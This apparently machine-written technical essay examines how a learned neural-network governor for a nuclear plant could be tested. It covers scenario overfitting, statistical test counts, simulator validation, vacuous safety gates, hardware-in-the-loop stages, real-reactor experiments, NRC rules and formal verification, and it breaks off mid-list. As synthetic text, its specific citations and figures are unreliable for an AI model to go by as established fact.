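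The sudden step does not appear in the training phases, and the combined scenario does not change the weights. But both could still influence which network Ibrahim and Lim kept, because they also used the fixed list of scenarios to select it. They evaluated the network every 80,000 steps during 15 million steps of training, which allows 187 evaluations, and the pipeline kept the snapshot with the best mean CRS. Their plot of training progress uses the same list.

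Choosing the best of many snapshots makes a lucky pass more likely. If each of 187 snapshots independently had a 1% chance of passing all the scenarios by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.99^187, or about 85%. Successive snapshots of one network resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller but still present. The verdict shows that the training produced a network that passes these scenarios, but it gives little information about how that network would handle a different scenario.

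The comparison with the conventional controllers is fairer than this may suggest, because Ibrahim and Lim also tuned those on a fixed catalogue of scenarios. But they adjusted only four numbers for the PID controller and three for the fuzzy one, while the network has 262,144 (512 × 512) weights between its two hidden layers alone. With that many weights, a network can adapt to details of the test scenarios that four gains cannot capture.

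An owner can avoid the problem by using separate sets of scenarios for training, for choosing a snapshot and for the gates. Someone outside the development team should prepare the gate scenarios. Some can be new versions of familiar ones, such as a 37-megawatt step at 212 seconds. Others should involve a kind of event that no training run included, such as a sticking valve. A controller that passes only the familiar kind may still be usable, but the owner should restrict it to those conditions.

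The tester can fix the tests in advance and still keep the scenarios secret. It can publish the thresholds, the types of disturbance and the rules for drawing their sizes, and give the random seed to the regulator. This lets everyone know what a controller must do to pass without letting anyone train it on the exact scenarios.

A held-out set loses its value once developers have seen the results and changed the controller. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, dealt with this when testing a device that detects sudden changes in strain. The device failed to raise the alarm for some changes just beyond its trip condition because an undocumented feature had rounded its time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. After correcting the configuration, the testers ran a fresh set of tests, with no failures.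 In a document on the UK EPR reactor design, the British regulator, ONR, also says that independent confidence-building measures, which include such tests, should be carried out on the final version of the software. For a learned controller, that means the frozen weights that will go into the plant.

### One run or thousands

Ibrahim and Lim run each scenario once, with fixed conditions and no random disturbances, and base their licensing conclusions only on these runs. They want results that an auditor can replay exactly, and argue that regulators ultimately ask for deterministic evidence. They separately report some runs with three random seeds. In future versions, they plan to represent uncertainty by adding fixed variations to the scenario list, still without random sampling.

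If the simulator, the scenario and the frozen network are all deterministic, repeating a run gives the same result and adds no information. Safety analyses also traditionally rely on single calculations with pessimistic assumptions. But a single calculation is enough only if the analyst can show that it covers the less severe cases. With a PID controller, an engineer can often argue that a smaller step of the same shape causes a smaller disturbance. A neural network may respond quite differently to similar inputs, so passing a 24-megawatt step does not guarantee passing a 10-megawatt one. DTAF offers no argument that its eight cases cover the others.

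Ibrahim and Lim say the aim is to show safety "beyond any statistical doubt". Determinism removes doubt only about what happens in scenarios that the tester has run, and the plant will mostly encounter other scenarios.

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) reports the conclusions of an expert panel that Brookhaven National Laboratory organized for the NRC. The panel agreed that "software failure is basically a deterministic process", since the same triggering conditions produce the same failure. It still considered failure probabilities meaningful, because nobody knows all the conditions that trigger failures or when they will occur in the plant.

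The calculation for a series of clean runs is short. Let p be the share of all the situations in service in which the controller would fail a gate. If the tester draws situations at random, one run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

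A controller that fails in 31% of situations (1 − 0.05^(1/8)) would still have a 5% chance of passing eight random tests, so eight passes cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

To find how many runs a given claim needs, solve the same equation for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. For p = 0.1%, it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs support a failure rate below about 3/n.

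| Failure rate below | Confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 31.3% | 95% | 8 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 46,050 |

Nuclear safety engineers know the figure of 59 from a method associated with the statistician Samuel Wilks. Analysts often want a value that covers at least 95% of possible outcomes, with 95% confidence. They can vary the uncertain inputs at random, run the calculation 59 times and take the highest result, such as the highest fuel temperature. The probability that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is only 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The method is attractive mainly because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The same "95/95" standard appears in the NRC's criterion for fuel in pressurized-water reactors, which limits how close the fuel may come to the point where a layer of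 steam insulates it from the cooling water.

Meeting a 95/95 criterion does not make a 5% failure rate acceptable for a governor. In a safety analysis, the 5% usually refers to uncertainty within one severe event that already includes pessimistic assumptions. A load-following governor may face two load changes a day, or 730 a year. At a 5% failure rate, it would fail a gate about 36 times a year, and at 1 in 1,000, a little less than once a year. To claim fewer than one failure in ten years, an owner needs about 22,000 clean runs.

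The tester also has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. A plan that allows one failure can meet the 95/95 standard with 93 runs. But if the tester plans 59 runs and adds 34 more if one fails, a controller with a true failure rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being accepted, above the 5% that the standard allows, because it can pass at either 59 or 93 runs. For a safety gate, it is usually better to investigate any failure as a fault and restart the test after the repair.

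These calculations require random, independent draws from the conditions the controller will face, which DTAF's scenarios are not. Ibrahim and Lim chose them by hand, so they may be harder or easier than typical operation. The scenarios also overlap, since the combined one is built from the others. Most importantly, the developers trained and selected the network on them. The 31% figure is therefore the best upper bound that eight passes could have given if the tests had been random, not an estimate of the SAC governor's failure rate.

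Kuball makes the same distinction between two kinds of test used at EDF Energy. Statistical tests use random draws from a model of how the device will be used, and give an upper limit on its failure probability. Enhanced functional tests use chosen scenarios, often aimed at a particular concern, and give confidence about that concern but don't quantify it. DTAF is a test of the second kind. Such tests are useful because random draws may contain very few severe events, but passing many of them does not give a failure rate.

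Computing time is a poor reason to stop at eight scenarios. If each of the 187 training evaluations covered all eight, they amounted to 1,496 runs. The same number of runs on random, held-out scenarios, without a failure, would support a failure rate below 0.2%. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* used 2,000 independent simulated runs to evaluate each version of its learned reactor controller. With the largest training set, 92.0% of runs ended within 1% of the target power, and none missed it by more than 10%. By the calculation above, this result would put the rate of misses larger than 10% below 0.15% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to normal conditions, because the tests included no sensor faults or abnormal operation.

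### How the nuclear industry tests protection software

Engineers have tested computer-based protection in this way since the first large systems appeared. Sizewell B in England was planned with a computer-based primary protection system and, according to Hansard (1989), a secondary system without computers. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme that tested a representative set of the equipment with a purpose-built harness as part of the safety demonstration.

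Later projects give a better idea of the number of tests.

| System | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental loop of the Advanced Test Reactor, US | 10,000 | No software or hardware failure triggered |
| Strain detector and alarm unit, EDF Energy | About 3,000 for each device | Configuration fault found; fresh tests passed |
| Protection system for Hinkley Point C, UK | 50,000 proposed | Planned to give 99% confidence |

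The American project is the best documented. Chu and colleagues tested the system that controls an experimental cooling loop in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and signals the reactor to shut down when conditions in the loop become abnormal. They began with the reactor's risk assessment, which lists combinations of failures that lead to such conditions and estimates how often each occurs. From the 200 most important combinations, they drew 10,000 cases in proportion to their frequency. They also randomly varied the details of each failure, such as whether a flow-control valve took 15 seconds to close, 45 seconds, or something in between. A thermal-hydraulic simulation turned each case into pressure, temperature and flow signals, and an automated test platform fed these to the real control system.

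None of the cases triggered a software defect or a random hardware failure. By the formula above, 10,000 clean runs put the failure probability below about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, for this mix of cases. One test seemed to fail, but the researchers could not reproduce the failure and attributed it to the test equipment. If it were a real failure, the limit would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000. All the cases started at full power, and the model only approximated failures outside the primary loop. A governor test would share these limitations.

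The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes the plan to run 50,000 tests on the protection software for Hinkley Point C. If all of them pass, the failure probability is below about 1 in 11,000 at 99% confidence. ONR (2024) reported in March that functional testing of the system was under way in Germany.

Testing becomes impractical for much stronger reliability claims. STUK, the Finnish regulator, has cited a requirement that a reactor shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. This is another reason to confine a learned controller behind independent protection.

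A governor works continuously, unlike a protection system, which acts on demand, so the tester has to define what counts as one run. A natural choice is a load change or disturbance, followed until the plant settles. Kuball describes a test of a pressure relief valve controller that is close to what a governor needs. The testers simulated the plant and randomly varied the volume of the steam pipes, the starting pressure and the way pressure rose and fell. They compared the new controller's response with that of a model controller and of the device it was replacing. The tests showed that the controller had been configured wrongly because the testers lacked information about its internal control algorithm. Once the configuration was corrected, the controller passed all the tests.

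The hardest part for a governor is determining the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs. Dispatch records can provide the load changes, grid recordings the frequency disturbances, and maintenance records the sensor and valve faults. The test result applies only to that profile, so if the owner later follows load twice as fast, the old runs no longer support the claimed failure rate.

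The tester should draw a separate set of runs for each important type of event and vary the conditions randomly within each set, because a single random set can miss rare events. Suppose a plant makes 730 load changes a year and loses its load once in ten years. A loss of load is then about one event in 7,300, and a random set of 2,995 runs has only a one-in-three chance of including one. A separate set of 299 loss-of-load runs without a failure, each with a different starting power, fuel age and instrument error, would support a claim that the failure rate in that event is below 1%. The owner can then combine each rate with the frequency of its event, much as Chu and colleagues took their cases from a risk assessment.

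## Showing that the simulator can support the verdict

Every run counted so far takes place in a simulator, and more runs can't make up for a poor simulator. If the simulator holds a plant variable constant, a million clean runs provide no evidence that the controller keeps that variable within its limit. A gate tests the controller only if the controller's commands can change the gate's variable in the simulator. The owner has to check this for every gate, and then determine how much the simulator's values may differ from the real plant's.

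### Following the valve through DTAF's equations

Ibrahim and Lim print their plant equations and constants, so a reader can trace what the steam valve affects. With v for the valve's opening, Pm for the turbine's mechanical power and Pe for the electrical output, in megawatts, the turbine side is:

3.0 × dPm/dt = 900 × v − Pm

Pe = 0.98 × Pm

When the valve opens, electrical output rises with a three-second lag. The GLFI gate compares this output with demand, so it tests the governor.

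The reactor side starts from reactivity, ρ, which measures how far the chain reaction is from balance. At zero the power stays steady, and above zero it rises. The reactor's heat P then warms the fuel (Tf) and the coolant (Tc):

ρ = ρext + αf × (Tf − Tf0) + αc × (Tc − Tc0)

30 × dTf/dt = P − 2 × (Tf − Tc)

50 × dTc/dt = 2 × (Tf − Tc) − 20 × (Tc − 270)

The term ρext represents outside influences such as control rods. The coefficients αf and αc determine how the reaction responds when temperatures differ from the reference values Tf0 and Tc0. Ibrahim and Lim set all three to zero, so a reactor that starts at steady power stays there. The valve opening v does not appear in these equations. The coolant transfers heat to a steam generator fixed at 270 °C, however much steam the turbine uses.

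The governor therefore cannot change the reactor power or the fuel temperature. At full power the fuel stays at 820 °C whether the valve is open, shut or swinging, so the 1,500 °C gate does not test the governor. The parameter ramp might change the fuel temperature if it alters one of the thermal constants, but the effect would be the same for all three governors.

A governor that shut the valve at the start of the run and kept it shut would pass this gate with 680 degrees to spare. If heat could leave only through the valve, and the reactor kept producing 1,000 megawatts, the fuel would reach 1,500 °C in about a minute, assuming the same heat capacities. A real plant would open other valves and shut down the reactor long before that, but a simulator for testing governors should at least show the temperatures starting to rise.

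The energy balance shows the same missing link. At an electrical output of 600 megawatts, the model converts 60% of the reactor's heat into electricity, and with the valve fully open it would convert 88%. Real pressurized-water reactors convert about a third.

Ibrahim and Lim say they removed the temperature feedback to isolate the controller's behavior deterministically, but a simulation with fixed nonzero coefficients is also deterministic. Without the feedback, extra steam flow can no longer raise the reactor's power, which is the main way a governor can disturb a pressurized-water reactor. Repairing the gate would require restoring the two coefficients and adding an equation in which steam pressure and temperature fall when the valve opens, because the model otherwise holds the steam generator at 270 °C. Such models exist, including one of a Korean small reactor with temperature feedback.

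### The frequency that should not differ

DTAF takes its frequency from an infinite bus, an idealized grid so large that no single plant can change its frequency. Each scenario specifies any frequency disturbance, so all three governors should receive exactly the same frequency. The under-frequency gate, whose 49 Hz threshold is already far too low, would then give all three the same result however they performed.

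The paper gives no equation for rotor speed. A generator connected to an infinite bus turns in step with the bus, so the valve could not cause a 5% overshoot. Real turbines overspeed mainly when the generator loses its connection to the grid, which DTAF's scenarios do not include.

The published results do not fit this description. These are the median lowest frequencies from the supplementary runs:

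| Governor | Full power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 58.956 Hz | 58.973 Hz |
| PID | 58.949 Hz | 58.901 Hz |
| Fuzzy | 58.949 Hz | 58.901 Hz |

The gap at full power is only 0.007 Hz, but the printed equations predict no gap at all. They also don't explain why the gap grows to 0.072 Hz at 80% power, because a given valve movement adds the same number of megawatts from any starting point. Ibrahim and Lim also plot rotor speed spiralling back to normal with the PID governor and returning smoothly with SAC, so their simulator must use some equation for speed.

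The size of the frequency drop hints at what that equation might be. Suppose a 600-megawatt plant were the only one on its grid, and its rotor stored 3,000 megajoules, a typical amount. After a 24-megawatt step, the rotor would lose about 79 megajoules during the 3.3-second delay in the valve and turbine. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, so the frequency would drop by about 1.3%, or 0.8 Hz. On a grid with 100,000 megawatts of similar machines, it would drop by about 0.005 Hz. The published minima are about 1 Hz below nominal, so the code may well simulate a small isolated grid that the paper does not describe.

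| Gate | Can the valve change the result, on the printed equations? |
|---|---|
| Fuel temperature at most 1,500 °C | No |
| Frequency at least 49.00 Hz | No, the scenario sets the frequency |
| Rotor speed at most 1.10, overshoot at most 5% | No equation for speed |
| TSS at most 1.00 | Only through valve effort and reversals, at most 0.40 in total |
| GLFI at least 0.90 | Yes |

TSS could distinguish between the governors only if the scenario's frequency and speed disturbance alone used at least 0.60 of the limit. GLFI is therefore the only gate that clearly tests the governor.

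### What an auditor should ask for

The mismatch shows that the printed equations probably aren't the model that produced the results, so nobody can judge the safety gates from the paper. The results may still be right.

The explanations of the network's actions raise the same doubt. Ibrahim and Lim fit a simple linear formula to the SAC governor's commands near a critical moment, and find that reactor power and fuel temperature have the largest weights. If both were constant in training, the network could not have learned how to react to them, and those weights mostly reflect its random starting values. If they varied, the code contains a link that the paper omits.

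The time step is a third problem. The model uses the forward Euler method, which assumes that each rate of change stays constant for a whole step. With the published neutron constants, a small error in reactor power should die away at a rate of about 65 per second. Over a step of 0.05 seconds, the method subtracts 65 × 0.05 = 3.25 times the error, which leaves an error of the opposite sign and more than twice as large. An error of one millionth of full power would grow to more than full power in under a second. The method is stable only for steps shorter than about 0.03 seconds. The published runs evidently did not diverge, so the code must use shorter steps for the neutrons, use another method or hold the power constant.

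An auditor could settle most of this with six requests:

1. The code and configuration files behind the published results, with the complete equations.
2. Recordings of reactor power, fuel temperature, frequency and rotor speed for all three governors in every scenario.
3. Two more runs of each scenario, one with the valve held fully open and one with it fully shut. If a variable follows the same path in both, its gate is almost certainly vacuous.
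4. A repeat of the runs with half the time step. The results should barely change.
5. A heat balance that accounts for the electricity produced.
6. A repeat with temperature feedback and a steam generator that responds to the valve.

The third request needs only 16 runs. Until the answers arrive, the auditor should record the fuel, frequency and speed gates as "not tested", since "passed" would suggest evidence that does not exist. According to the paper's introduction, a complete audit package will be released publicly, but the code and results are available only on request.

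Ibrahim and Lim disclose many of the simplifications, including that the infinite bus leaves out slow power swings between regions and that the thermal model cannot calculate the fuel's margin to the boiling crisis. But they do not mention that their choices disable the fuel temperature gate, and they call the model "validated" without reporting any comparison with measurements.

Their roadmap would fix most of this. It restores the temperature feedback, adds the missing steam-side dynamics, and replaces the infinite bus with a network of several areas whose frequency can vary. It also couples the governor to a more detailed thermal model, to be checked against a power company's records. Each upgrade comes with a new kind of evidence and often a new gate, such as one on thermal limits. The roadmap sets no order, but the plant model should come first because every later test depends on it.

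### How nuclear engineers qualify a simulation code

The nuclear industry has an established way to decide whether a simulation is good enough for a licence. The Federal Register (2006) announced the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, and a matching review plan for the agency's staff. The guide covers an "evaluation model", meaning a computer code plus its inputs, assumptions and procedures. It is written for safety analysis, so it may not apply to a simulator used only to test a non-safety governor, but its method still suits such a simulator.

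The engineers first define which plant and events the simulator must cover and which quantities it must predict. They can qualify it only for a specific purpose, because a code that predicts turbine power well may be useless for fuel temperature. For a governor, the purpose might be to predict the highest reactor power and the lowest steam pressure during load changes between 50% and 100% power.

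A group of experts then lists the physical phenomena and ranks them by their effect on those quantities. In a ten-minute load change, the reactor's response to coolant temperature would rank near the top. Xenon would rank low over ten minutes but high over ten hours. The model must include every phenomenon with a high rank. DTAF's printed model would fail this requirement before anyone had compared it with data.

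The engineers next validate the simulator by comparing it with experiments. Some tests isolate one phenomenon, such as the time a valve takes to open on a test bench, while others record the response of a whole system, such as a plant's power and pressure during a commissioning test. Small experiments need a scaling analysis, because heat and flow in a small loop may behave differently from those in a full-size plant. As with held-out scenarios, the engineers must set aside some experimental records and not use them to adjust the simulator.

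The owner then includes the measured error in the gate. The worked example for reactor power gave 106% before simulator error and assumed two points for that error. An owner could calculate this allowance from recorded load changes. In this example, again with invented data, the real peak was higher than the simulated one by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. To cover 95% of future errors with 95% confidence, the engineer adds to this average the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of records.

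| Plant records | Factor | Allowance for simulator error | Gate on peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 2.5 points | 103.5% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.9 points | 104.1% |
| 30 | 2.22 | 1.5 points | 104.5% |

More plant data loosens the limit the controller must meet, even if the simulator is no more accurate. The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the gate's scenarios resemble the recorded ones. Records of 10% load steps are little help in estimating the error in a ramp from full to half power.

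An NRC review standard lists the documents that staff expect with such a model: a description of the model, an account of how the applicant identified accident scenarios, a code assessment, an uncertainty analysis, a theory manual, a user manual and the quality assurance programme. Ibrahim and Lim supply parts of the model description, the scenario account and the theory manual. They do not supply the code assessment and uncertainty analysis, which would give an owner the allowance in the table.

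### From software to hardware to the plant

Even a qualified plant model leaves out much of the equipment between the network and the steam, so engineers add the real equipment in stages.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | The control law | Bad commands in simulated events | Delays, hardware faults, errors in the plant model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer and its wiring, sometimes the valve | Delays, missed deadlines, broken signals, valve friction | Errors in the plant model |
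| Shadow operation | The plant's measurements | Real noise and drift, conditions absent from training | The effect of the controller's own commands |
| Limited control | The whole plant | The plant's actual response, valve wear over months | Severe events, which nobody would cause on purpose |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers load the controller onto the computer that will run it in the plant. They connect that computer to a real-time simulator, which supplies the electrical signals that the plant's sensors would send. In DTAF the governor receives measurements and sends commands without delay, but real filters, networks and processors take time. If they add 0.2 seconds, the governor's response to a swing that repeats every two seconds reaches the valve a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees, later. Engineers often leave a margin of only 45 to 60 degrees of added lag before a control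 loop starts to oscillate, so this delay would use up most of it.

The hardware also produces faults that a programmer might not think to simulate. Many industrial sensors send between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 meaning zero, so a broken wire can be recognized because it carries no current. If the control computer's software instead treats no current as a very low frequency, the governor will open the valve. Testers can check for this by pulling out the wire. They can also stop the processor to check that the watchdog, a timer that detects a stalled computer, switches control to the backup.

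Testing with a real valve on the bench shows the effects of friction. A sticking valve doesn't move until the command has changed enough, and then it jumps. In DTAF's model, a jump of 0.5% of full travel changes power by 4.4 megawatts. The governor detects too much power and reverses the command, the valve sticks again, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. The printed model has no friction, so training in it never exposes a network to this problem. Engineers can also use the bench to count reversals and measure wear over weeks.

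Ibrahim and Lim plan a hardware-in-the-loop stage with measured delays, imperfect valves and watchdogs, using the same scenarios and gates. Reusing them makes the results easy to compare but also carries over every fault in the plant model. A real control computer connected to the equations as printed would pass the fuel temperature gate as surely as the software does.

Shadow operation is the easiest way to involve the plant. The network receives live measurements, and engineers record its commands without sending them to the valve. They can then let the network move the valve within a narrow band around the conventional governor's command and widen the band as the evidence grows.

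### Tests on real reactors

A 2026 experiment on PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University, is the closest a learned system has come to limited control of a reactor. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*, PUR-1 produces enough power for about ten microwave ovens and is the only fully digital reactor the NRC has licensed. A Purdue team built a digital twin of it in 2023, a simulation that takes in live data from the reactor's sensors.

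Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the experiment, which linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia in real time. The system calculated movements of an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor to smooth out small power fluctuations, without anyone on site moving a rod by hand.

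The team first did this with an automatic control loop and no AI, then added a reinforcement-learning model to make the loop more autonomous. The model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the same sequence. Neither account makes clear whether the model directly determined the rod movements or adjusted the settings of the existing loop, a difference that matters a great deal for a safety gate.

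During the experiment, the system made only small corrections with an auxiliary rod, and the reactor's own safety systems could override it throughout. This is the confinement behind independent protection described earlier for governors. Idaho National Laboratory calls the experiment a first without naming a region, while *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) limits the claim to the United States.

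The published accounts give no tracking error, communication delay, number of runs or acceptance threshold, so the experiment is a demonstration, not a qualification test. It is good evidence that a remote computer can safely move a rod in a real reactor under these conditions, but a governor's owner can learn much less from it about plant dynamics. PUR-1 has no turbine, and at such low power the fuel barely warms and little xenon builds up, so temperature feedback, the effect missing from DTAF, hardly matters there either.

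Idaho National Laboratory's PROMETHEUS is much more ambitious. POWER reports that the laboratory's director, John Wagner, described it to Congress in January 2026 as a reactor that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate "with minimal human intervention". In February the laboratory announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA to train models, speed up reactor simulation codes and evaluate computers for real-time operation.

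Two small reactors at the laboratory are meant to supply data for validating the digital twins. NRAD is a 300-kilowatt research reactor built in 1977. MARVEL is a microreactor cooled by liquid sodium and potassium, designed to produce 85 kilowatts of electricity, and the laboratory expected to connect it to a local grid in late 2027 or early 2028. As of that February report, PROMETHEUS consisted of plans and partnerships and had not yet run a reactor autonomously. Its data could be valuable for validation, though a liquid-metal microreactor poorly represents the steam side of a large pressurized-water plant.

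### Reusing data from federal reactors

The law partly determines how far an owner may rely on data from somebody else's reactor. On October 22, 2026, the NRC announced a new rule on this, according to Defense Daily's *NRC Finalizes DoE, Pentagon-Authorized Reactor Regulatory Path*. The rule lets applicants for a commercial reactor licence support their case with analyses and test data from demonstration programmes run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (also called the Defense Department). ExecutiveGov reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and that the rule takes effect 30 days after its publication in the Federal Register.

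The rule, which the NRC proposed in April 2026, carries out an executive order of May 2025. Under the order, the NRC must focus only on risks from the new commercial use and not revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed (Federal Register, 2026). Read literally, this could leave the NRC with no occasion to discover that a federal programme had accepted a learned controller's simulator with a vacuous gate.

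FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would weaken independent review. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule allows it to skip an independent review, and it added a subsection confirming that applicants must still meet every existing requirement, so a reviewer can still ask for the code. Reviewers may not have time, however, since FedScoop also describes unusually high staff losses at the agency.

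The NRC has also issued guidance on using such data. The guidance is voluntary and took effect on November 23, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The rule and the guidance are about reactor designs, and the published summaries do not mention learned controllers.

Suppose a developer runs a microreactor with a learned controller on a military base for two years, then applies to build the same design for a town. The base's records could help validate the simulator and would show how the valves wore and how often sensors failed. But the base may have had a steady load, while the town's demand doubles every evening. The developer would have to list that difference, add the town's load changes to the scenarios, and measure the simulator's error again for changes of that size.

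## Adding formal proof and run-time safety filters

Even a well-validated simulator shows only what happens in the runs the tester chooses. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller keeps the modelled plant within a limit from every starting state in a given range, including states that no test run visited. They can also add a run-time safety filter, which checks each command during operation and replaces unsafe ones. Both need their own pass/fail gates, because a proof may rest on a poor plant model and a filter may fail or intervene too often.

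### What proof adds to test runs

Thousands of random simulation runs can still miss a dangerous state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, simulated a rover that steers around obstacles in the dark while the error in its estimated position grows. From each starting state, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. The results changed little after about 1,000 runs, yet they missed many starting states from which a collision was possible, because those collisions required sequences of errors that random draws rarely produce. The paper's formal reachability analysis found these states and could also produce error sequences that led to a collision.

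The proof uses reachability analysis. In its simplest form, engineers start with a set of plant states, calculate a set that contains every state the plant could be in a moment later, and repeat. If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden region, no run from the starting set can break the limit during the period the calculation covers.

### A governor small enough to check by hand

In DTAF's turbine model, output approaches the level set by the valve with a three-second lag. Let x be the gap between output and demand in megawatts, and w the gap that the present valve position would eventually leave. If demand is constant and the short delay in the valve mechanism is ignored, then:

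3 × dx/dt = w − x

Suppose demand has just changed by up to 24 megawatts in either direction. Suppose also that, for every gap in that range, the network's valve command is within 0.68% of full travel of the correct position. In this model 0.68% of travel is worth 6 megawatts, so w always lies between −6 and 6. The size of the gap after t seconds is then at most:

6 + 18 × e^(−t/3)

This bound is 24 megawatts at the start, 12.6 after three seconds and 6.9 after nine.

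The tracking gate proposed earlier requires the plant's output to come within 5 megawatts of demand within 30 seconds and stay there for a minute. The bound on the gap between output and demand never falls below 6 megawatts, so it doesn't prove that the governor passes. The governor could still pass, because the real gap may be much smaller.

Checking the network over a narrower range can settle the question. After nine seconds the gap is within 7 megawatts, so only the network's behavior in that range still matters. If its command there is always within 2 megawatts of the correct position, the bound on the gap drops to 5 megawatts about a second and a half later and keeps falling towards 2. In the model, the governor then passes for every load step up to 24 megawatts, including the 10-megawatt step that a single 24-megawatt test could not cover.

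### Bounding the network's output

The example assumed a limit on the network's error. A neural-network verifier is a program that calculates such limits. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one of them works. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Here is a toy network with one ReLU and an input x between 0 and 1:

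y = 2x − ReLU(2x − 1)

The simplest method bounds each term separately. The term 2x lies between 0 and 2 and the ReLU term between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method combines the smallest 2x with the largest ReLU term even though both depend on the same x.

The alpha-beta-CROWN program instead encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. In this range the ReLU term is at most x and at least 2x − 1, so y is at least 2x − x = x, which is never below 0, and at most 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. The result, 0 to 1, is exact. In a larger network the lines fit less well, so the program splits the input range into smaller pieces and bounds each separately. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

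The program returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A falsified result comes with an input that breaks the requirement. An unknown result means the program ran out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

### A published example with a camera

Lin and colleagues also analyse an aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway. Its state consists of its distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway, and its heading. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a short formula converts the estimates into a turn rate. The aircraft moves at 5 metres a second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds.

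They first measured the network's errors on simulated runway images. They then worked backwards from the runway's edge to find every state from which the worst possible sequence of errors could push the aircraft off. The aircraft was safe from its starting point when the error limits covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but not when they covered 99.7%. Some other settings of the formula remained safe at 99.7%, so the analysis also helped to choose a better controller.

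The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32% of errors, or about one in 310. One bad image will not necessarily send the aircraft off the runway, but the same defect could affect many images in a row. A nuclear plant owner would have the same problem with sensor errors, and would need to show how often those errors exceed the range the proof covers.

### Size and the plant model

The aircraft calculation used a grid of about a million points and took at most two seconds. Lin and colleagues also verified a neural-network controller for the rover, on a grid of 100 million points that included time as a dimension. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes. The main obstacle to using the method on a whole plant is that the grid grows rapidly with the number of variables. The reactor model in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* has 22 state variables, so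 a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10^44 points.

Methods that follow whole sets of states avoid the grid, but their bounds are usually looser. In a simplified rover test, the region that a popular tool of this kind marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. Its errors accumulated from one time step to the next. Splitting the set helps, but halving the range of each of 22 variables once produces about four million pieces. The most realistic targets are therefore small parts of the plant, such as a turbine and its governor, with worst-case assumptions about everything connected to them.

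A proof also applies only to the equations it uses. In DTAF's printed equations, the valve doesn't affect the fuel, so a proof that every governor meets the fuel temperature limit would be correct but useless. Even a better model differs from the plant, so the engineer should include the model's measured error in the proof as a disturbance that always acts in the worst direction.

### A certificate as a gate

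A machine-checked proof can serve as a gate that the controller passes only if the verifier returns "verified." Before running the verifier, the tester records the requirement, the range of starting states, the allowed sensor and model errors, and the version of the plant model. If the verifier returns "falsified," the tester can replay the counterexample in the full simulator to check whether the fault is real. An "unknown" result is not evidence of a fault, but the owner can claim only what the test runs support.

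The tester can give the verifier more time after an unknown result. This differs from repeating a random test until it passes, because a correct proof cannot succeed by luck. Narrowing the range of starting states, however, changes what the owner can claim, so the record should show it.

Reachability proofs usually cover a limited time. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and that falls whenever the plant is away from the target. Li and colleagues show how a verifier can check these conditions over a region, except within a tiny tolerance of the target.

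As with ordinary gates, the tester should try the deliberately bad governors first. If the governor that never moves the valve is certified, either the requirement or the model is wrong.

### Correcting each command

A full proof may be out of reach for a learned controller, but a filter needs to check only one command at a time. One common design uses a control barrier function, written h, which measures the distance to a limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The filter repeats these steps for every command:

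1. Calculate h from the latest measurements.
2. Use a plant model to predict how fast the proposed command would change h.
3. If dh/dt + α × h is at least zero, send the command unchanged.
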